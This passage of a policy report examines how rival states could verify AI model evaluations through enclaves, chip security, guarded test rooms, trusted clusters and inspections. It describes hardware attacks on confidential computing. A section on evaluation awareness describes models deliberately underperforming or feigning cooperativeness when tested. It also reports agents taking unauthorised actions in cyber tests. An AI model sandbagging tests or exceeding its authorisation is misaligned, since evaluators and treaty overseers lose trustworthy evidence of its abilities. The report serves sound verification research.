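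None of these attacks read the GPU's own memory, where M's weights would be held for most of the test. But *CloakLM* (2026) points out that Nvidia's confidential mode controls which programs may read that memory and does not encrypt it, because encryption would slow every calculation too much. The memory sits in the same package as the GPU, so reaching it takes much more skill than fitting a device to a memory socket. A state laboratory might have that skill, and if it succeeded, it would find the weights unencrypted.

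### Two assessments of current chips

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that secure evaluation was "nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations", using a method that runs both the test and the public service in enclaves and compares the hashes. They rated the feasibility of showing that the trained, tested and served models are identical as medium, and estimated that it would take one to four years of work. They doubted the chips, because Nvidia did not design its confidential mode to withstand advanced physical attacks and AI chips had not had the long real-world testing that would justify confidence in them.

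Both halves of that judgement have held up. The Gemini run showed that two organisations could carry out a basic test with real secrets, and researchers have since published methods of attacking the hardware. Scher and Thiergart warned that if existing chips had unfixable flaws, even simple guarantees might take several years. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory connection to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

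Baker and colleagues reach a similar view and explain why the hardware remains vulnerable. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Nvidia had no programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and other companies rarely offer more than $100,000 even for critical ones. Stronger security often makes a chip slower or delays its release, so both buyers and sellers have reasons to accept weaker security. Fixing a flaw in the silicon usually requires replacing the chip. At $30,000 each, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

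Baker and colleagues leave open the possibility that existing chips are secure enough, but TEE.fail and DDRop make that less plausible, at least for a chip held by the state that wants to break it.

### The research that better chips would need

Baker and colleagues list several hardware research tasks that need to be done before states could trust on-chip checks. One is to develop open designs for a chip's security components, which experts from both sides could study and attack. Chipmakers would then have to adopt these designs in their leading products. The part that holds the keys should be small and separate from the rest, because a simple circuit is easier to check. But even small, dedicated security chips have a poor record, and one expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every one they got hold of.

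An open design is useful only if the finished chip matches it. Laboratories can already check this by removing a chip's layers one at a time, photographing each with an electron microscope, and comparing the images with the design. This destroys the chip, and a modern chip can have 100 layers. To save time, a laboratory could work on many copies at once, each taken down to a different layer, or examine only the part that handles security.

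Because the check destroys the chip, B can examine only a sample. Suppose the two states need eight GPUs for tests of M, and A supplies 160. B picks eight at random to use and has the other 152 taken apart. If A had doctored one chip, the probability that it would be among the eight is 8 ÷ 160, or 5%. If A had doctored two, the probability that both would be among the eight is about 0.2%. At $30,000 a chip, the examination would use up $4.6 million of hardware, which a state could afford. The method assumes that the laboratory always recognises a doctored chip. Random sampling also doesn't protect against a weakness in the design itself, so the experts would have to check the design for hidden features too.

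The signing keys need a separate solution, because a designer normally has the authority to approve new firmware, and an untrusted one could approve a malicious version. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the designer's keys and giving that authority to someone else. They also propose that the two states produce the list of correct measurements together, so that neither has to accept the designer's.

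The last item is a tamper-proof enclosure for the whole server. It would block devices like DDRop without any change to the processor, as long as the enclosure's makers are trustworthy and nobody fitted such a device before the enclosure was sealed. Chipmakers have begun to build some physical protection into their chips. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is adding it to the back of its Versal chips, but these are programmable chips, not the server processors that run enclaves.

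### A site that both states guard

Until better chips exist, the states could protect the machine by guarding the room that holds it. Scher and Thiergart describe a mutually trusted data centre, where both sides consider a leak very unlikely. Baker and colleagues work out how to divide the guarding between the two sides. If their plan were applied to M, B would supply, secure and operate the computers in an inner room, and A would control an outer room around it. A's guards would decide which cables lead out, block radio signals, search people as they leave, and supervise the operators.

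This arrangement avoids the problem in the table of hosts and makers because the state that runs the machine no longer controls the building. B can trust the score because it owns the hardware. A can let B handle the hardware because 744 GB of weights cannot leave through a cable that carries only a short result, and a guard can find a disk that someone is carrying. Nuclear inspections work similarly, with representatives of the host state accompanying the inspectors at all times.

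A's supervisors must be able to see what the operators are doing without reading B's prompts, so the program should never display them. Afterwards the machine's memory and disks hold both secrets, and it is safest to destroy those parts while both sides watch. Guards can also take bribes. Baker and colleagues answer that A already runs this risk in its own data centres. That is true, but the engineers there do not usually work for a rival government.

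A guarded room protects the test but not the thousands of servers that run M for the public. Those servers remain in A's buildings, where A could forge serving reports with a stolen key. Scher and Thiergart also warn that at such a site it may be hard to ensure that the right model is on the machine.

### A small trusted cluster

The same room could help with both problems. Baker and colleagues use "trusted cluster" to mean a small group of computers that both states can secure, separate from the data centres they are checking. The cluster would already hold M's weights from the test, so B could use it to recompute a random sample of the answers that A's servers gave the public. If the answers match, the public is receiving the model that B tested, regardless of what the servers report.

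The cluster need not be large. The 1% sample in the recomputation example was about 580 tokens a second, which one eight-GPU machine like Pour Demain's could probably handle by checking many answers at once. Guarding one room is also much easier than guarding all of A's data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that hardware security is hardest when a state buys chips from an untrusted supplier and the state under inspection operates them. A cluster that B supplies and runs avoids both conditions.

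The main difficulty is matching A's chips. If B uses a different kind, A has to convert M's code and B has to tolerate larger rounding differences. If B uses the same kind and A's companies made it, the chip might contain a hidden feature that makes false answers pass. Baker and colleagues suggest building the rest of the machine from trusted parts and comparing the results of test cases run on several kinds of hardware. They also consider emulating A's chip in software, but one expert estimated that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing, so B could do it only for tiny samples.

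### Chips from several makers, including Chinese ones

Running the same test on chips from several makers would make a false score less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three makers has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. A false score would require all three to be compromised, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A leak would require only one, and the probability that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. B would like this arrangement much more than A would. They could agree to use it inside the guarded room, where a compromised chip has no way to send data out.

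The makers are also less independent than the calculation assumes. DDRop affects both Intel and AMD because both left out the same protection, so an attacker who can break one maker's hardware may be able to break the other's with the same device.

If one of the states is China, it will want a Chinese chip among them. Little is publicly known about these chips. Baker and colleagues list Huawei, Nvidia, Google and Graphcore among the designers that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips. The 2025 and 2026 attacks described above were all on American products, but this is not evidence that Huawei's protections are stronger, because outsiders may not have tried to break them.

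Chinese chips would matter most if China were verifying an American model. China would supply the machine in the inner room and would probably prefer Huawei's hardware to Nvidia's, in which case the American owner would have to convert its model to run on it. If a Chinese company serves its models publicly on Huawei chips, the serving reports will carry Huawei's signature, and Washington would have to trust a company under Beijing's authority. Recomputing sampled answers on a trusted cluster would be more convincing.

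### Checks that would all have to fail

Baker and colleagues do not expect any single safeguard to be enough, so they propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each is meant to verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat them all. If three layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

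The two states could design the taps and sensors together, keep them simple, and fit them to existing machines, so a flaw in an AI chip would not disable them. But most of these devices do not exist yet, and the sensors infer what a chip is doing from outside, so they could be wrong. The three layers that depend on people need little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work.

How independent the layers are depends on the violation. A large secret deployment needs many engineers, a lot of electricity and many chips, so it leaves evidence that each layer can detect. Forging one test report might take a few loyal technicians and a device that costs less than $200. A group that small might never produce a whistleblower, and power readings would look like those of an ordinary evaluation. For the test itself, a guarded room would help B more than additional layers would.

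The layers also protect A much less than they protect B. They can reveal that A has cheated, so that B can respond, but they cannot recover M's weights once B has copied them. A therefore has reason to insist on controlling the outer room before it lets the weights into any machine that B can touch.

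## What an authentic test result can tell a treaty partner

Suppose every technical check in the agreement between A and B succeeds. The two states guard the test room together, nobody has tampered with the chips, the hashes match, and M scores 44% on B's secret test of weapons knowledge, below the agreed limit of 50%. B can then be confident that this file gave those answers to those prompts. But B signed the agreement to keep dangerous models out of wide use, and a dangerous model could also score 44% and pass every check.

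### Whether the test measures the danger

Even if a state can prove a model's score, someone still has to work out whether the limit addresses the risk behind it. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which their framework does not cover. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is at an early stage. They think many important properties of a model may remain impossible to verify even after states can keep the test secure and show that they have the right model.

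B's test measures what M knows, but B fears that M will help someone build a weapon, which also takes planning, noticing mistakes and adapting when a step fails. A model could be good at these despite a patchy memory for facts, while one that has memorised the textbooks might be no more useful than a library. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) argue in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* that many existing tests are badly suited to agents, AI systems that act on their own over time and pursue open-ended goals. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of serious security flaws in real software, and in early 2026 Anthropic withheld it from the public for fear that it would help attackers. An exam on computer security would probably not have revealed this ability.

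Testing an agent takes more than a list of prompts. Because the enclave is closed to the outside world, B would have to build an imitation network or laboratory inside it and then study what M did there. A single score can leave out the most important findings. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) cites a report, published that August by Britain's AI Security Institute, of 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber tests. A score for hacking skill would not reflect such actions, and if A and B let only a pass or a fail leave the enclave, B would not learn whether M had done anything similar.

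### Whether the test drew out M's full strength

A model may be able to do more than it did in the test. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their tests less rigorous. They also depend on companies choosing to let them in. One person interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies. A treaty would give B a right to test, but B would still be short of time, and A would have to approve every change to B's code.

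M is six points below the limit, but ordinary differences in test conditions can change a score by that much, as the answer format did in the Cambridge prototype. Researchers suspected that a shorter reasoning time lowered the scores of the resellers' versions of Gemini by much more.

A test score also depends on how many attempts the test allows. Suppose M has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem each time it tries. It will score about 10% on a test of such problems that allows one attempt at each. A user who makes ten independent attempts at one of them, and can recognise a correct solution, succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

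A knows which settings make M perform best and has no reason to tell B. The agreement should therefore fix the reasoning time, the number of attempts and the available tools in advance. It should also give B time to experiment with M in the enclave before the official run. Otherwise the official run would be B's only chance to learn how to get good answers from M.

### Whether M behaves differently under test

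*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes two ways a model that recognises a test can mislead its evaluators. It may deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous abilities. It may also act more cooperative or honest than it would in ordinary use, particularly if it infers that only models that seem safe will be released. A could train M to do this, or the behaviour could arise unintentionally in training.

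The identity checks would not reveal the problem, because the file is the same in both settings. Hiding the prompts doesn't solve it either. The enclave keeps them from A's staff, but M still has to process them, and several hundred questions about weapons in a row look like a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for this kind of risk, argues that evaluations have to be hard to game, especially when the concern is losing control of a model.

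Recomputation gives B a sample of M's real answers to the public, which B can use as a partial check on M's conduct. Suppose M answers 2% of 500 test prompts harmfully and 6% of 500 comparable prompts from the public sample. The four-point gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Finding truly comparable prompts would be the hard part.

This check is much less useful for detecting hidden abilities, because few members of the public ask for help with weapons, so B would have little to compare. B would need grey-box access to examine M's internal signals for evidence of abilities that its answers don't show. Pour Demain's pilot recorded such signals inside an enclave, but nobody has shown that they reliably reveal when a model is withholding abilities in a test of this kind.

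### Tools that arrive after the test

M's abilities will also grow after the test, even if nobody changes its weights, because customers connect models to search engines, laboratory software and other models. These tools run on the customers' own machines, so A's serving reports do not cover them, and A may not know about them.

A small improvement at each step can greatly raise the success rate on a long task. If a task has ten steps and M completes each one correctly 90% of the time, it finishes the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A tool that catches some of its mistakes might raise the rate for each step to 97%. M would then finish the task about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰), with the same weights and hash.

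B could respond by giving every score an expiry date. It would retest M in the enclave every six months, say, using the best tools then on sale. The states could also set the limit low enough to leave room for improvements. A would resist a wide margin because that would keep some harmless models off the market.

### What an authentic result is still good for

These problems affect passes much more than failures, because M can hide an ability it has but, apart from lucky guesses, cannot show one it lacks. If M scores 80%, B has good evidence that M is too capable, even if the test is flawed. A score of 44% shows only that this test, under these conditions, did not find a problem. A rule that requires a test before release would therefore stop some dangerous models and miss others.

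A and B can also use authentic results to keep a register of M's hash, its score and the test conditions. If researchers discover a new danger a year later, B can ask for a test of exactly the same file, and the servers reporting that hash are the ones affected. Without the register, the two states would first have to agree on which file A had tested.

Baker and colleagues add that much of the work is the same whatever the rule is. The states must establish which models, data and code the owner used, and can then run any tests they like. If the weapons quiz turns out to be a poor measure, A and B can replace it and keep the enclaves, hashes and guarded room.

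Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the objection to all this in its title, and asks how to make results useful now that key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators in. An owner can truthfully announce that independent experts tested its model even if they had only two days, an old version and no useful tools. Under a treaty, this would be worse than an empty announcement, because A could cite the test as proof of compliance.

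Better rules on access would answer part of the objection. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Charnock and colleagues note that the code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. The newsletter also reports that Carly Tryens of AVERI, the institute that tested Gemini, argues that such rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them. Tryens sees enclaves as a middle way between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

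An enclave could also make the conditions of access easier to check. The signed report could list the hash of the file, the number of prompts, the reasoning time, the tools and the hours of access B had. B could publish the requests A refused. Outsiders would then have some basis for judging how much weight to give a pass.

### Inspectors on site and access for governments

B could also rely on people in place of some of the technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. For example, chips that report their own location could show B where A's AI chips are, but they would need better protection against tampering. Inspectors could instead visit A's data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which Scher and Thiergart think could start immediately.

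Inspectors can verify a declared chip count by hand with little work, because they only need to check a sample. Suppose A declares 100,000 chips in 12,500 machines and has secretly moved 125 of the machines elsewhere. Inspectors who look for 300 machines chosen at random from A's list have about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. At five minutes per machine, this takes 25 hours of work. A could still own chips that it never declared, so Scher and Thiergart would also track chips from the factory onwards. They consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips.

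Inspectors can also use physical access instead of reading A's code. Scher and Thiergart describe limiting the connections between groups of chips. Each group of, say, 128 chips has fast internal links and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text to and from users, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. An inspector could check the cabling without learning anything about A's software.

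Baker and colleagues point out that refusing to cooperate can count as a sign of cheating, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. So if A turned inspectors away, B could treat that as evidence that A was violating the treaty.

Sending evaluators works less well for the test itself, because B's prompts would still run on A's computer unless the states used a guarded room or a secure enclave. Evaluators who can see more can also leak more. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, worked with 39 experts on a matrix that matches kinds of access with their risks.

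Governments can instead test models from their own companies, as the United States began to arrange in 2026. An executive order that June set up a classified assessment of models' cyber abilities. It asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models above a secret threshold before those models go to selected "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that independent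 scholars cannot verify the process.

If outsiders in the United States cannot check the results, a rival state certainly cannot. If A's security agency tested M in secret and announced that it passed, B would have only A's word, which is a promise rather than the proof that Dong's title calls for. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports mutual exchange on testing methods but says that China would refuse to be "folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States alone defines.

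Members of Congress have proposed three firmer arrangements, none of which is law. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praises the FRONTIER Act because experts outside the companies would judge whether a company's safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The commentary predicts that this would create a market for independent checking, with its own engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the other two. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

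Brundage and colleagues note that many industries rely on independent auditors who read confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can use. The outsiders need to trust the auditor, and A and B may not have one they both trust. Domestic oversight would still help an agreement, because A's government has to know what its own companies are running before it can declare that to B.

| | Test in an enclave | Evaluators or inspectors on site | Testing by A's own government |
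|---|---|---|---|
| Whom B has to trust | Chipmakers and whoever hosts the machine | A's staff and computers, unless B brings its own | A's government |
| Are B's prompts secret from A? | Yes, if the hardware holds | Only on a machine that A cannot read | B's prompts are not used |
| Does it help to find undeclared models? | No | Yes, if inspectors may count chips | Only for A's government |
| Experience so far | Pilots between cooperating organisations | Routine in nuclear inspections | US voluntary framework, unpublished by 10 September 2026 |

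### Whether the tools or the political will must come first

Some argue for building verification tools first because governments avoid commitments they cannot check. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that lawmakers in both the United States and China seemed to be retreating from ambitious rules because each government feared falling behind the other. If each could verify the other's restraint, neither would have to choose between caution and keeping up. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* for a pact that needs no trust, since restraint is rational for each side if it has enough confidence that the other is constrained too.

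The advocates' main precedent is nuclear arms control. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* argues that verification technology made extraordinary cooperation on nuclear weapons possible. Amodo develops verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Scher and Thiergart, who have no product to sell, also think that good verification could help bring about agreements, and cite earlier cases in which it did.

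Verification might pay for itself. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to whole countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how buyers use the chips, it could meet the same security aims while letting American companies sell more of them.

The opposing view is that governments are not yet willing to be bound, so better tools would go unused. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, and say that verification would need it, along with some participation from the inspected countries. They also expect most of the methods they describe to need years of research first. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that a US–China deal on AI would not be hard and could fit on one page. ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) is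 far more pessimistic. American officials had hoped for a dedicated round of talks before that month's summit, and for a joint working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate, but after many delays AI and trade were combined in one meeting.

Some proposals would need very little verification. Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls "AI safety in parallel" modest and pragmatic. Under this approach, each country would make its own models safer for its own reasons, so neither would have to inspect the other. By contrast, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a group of countries that caps the size of training runs and curbs dangerous research. Verification is central to their plan because the parties do not trust each other. Capping the size of training runs avoids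 the question of whether a test for weapons capabilities is any good, but states would still have to ask whether size is a good measure of danger.

Much of the disagreement is about what is holding governments back. If they want limits but fear that the other side will cheat, working demonstrations remove that fear. If the leading country wants to stay ahead, demonstrations alone will not persuade it. Events in 2026 fit the second explanation better. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that after the September summit, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

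This could change quickly. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to deep and fairly rapid cooperation, even between rivals in the first case. Such a shock could create political will within months, but verification tools take years to develop. That is a good reason to build and test them now, even if no government has asked for them. The expense would be far smaller than the damage from a crisis in which both sides wanted an agreement but neither could check it.

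### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024 the United States and China declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, and then held no official AI talks for two years. Their leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the only AI item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) was a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to continue in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Nothing on the list concerns verification. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes the same two steps based on the White House's account, and notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree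 to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found the steps noteworthy, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

The closest either government came to the subject was a speech on 10 November in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also mentions sharing testing methods. Exchanging methods isn't verification, because each country would still test its own models and report what it liked. But it would be a useful first step, since A and B cannot set a limit on a score until they agree on how to measure it. They could compare methods without showing each other the secret prompts.

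The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

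The methods for checking models would do little to verify this pledge. Whether an officer approves a strike depends on procedures and people, and the weights contain no record of it. A weight hash, an enclave test and a zero-knowledge proof would all give the same result whether or not the officer was there.

No government has announced a trial of these methods with a rival. In the pilots, the British and Singaporean governments worked with companies rather than another state. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, sets out approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and concludes that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic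 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that competition between the two countries leaves any talks on AI safety vulnerable to disputes over access and verification.

A first trial need not involve secrets. The 2024 rehearsal used a public model and five public questions, and took 28 minutes. An American and a Chinese institute could repeat it with an open-weight model on Nvidia's H200, the chip used in Pour Demain's pilot and the most advanced one China can buy under US licences. Bessent says Chinese orders for the H200 have been few because China is trying to develop its own chips. If that continues, the two countries will have less hardware in common for such a trial.
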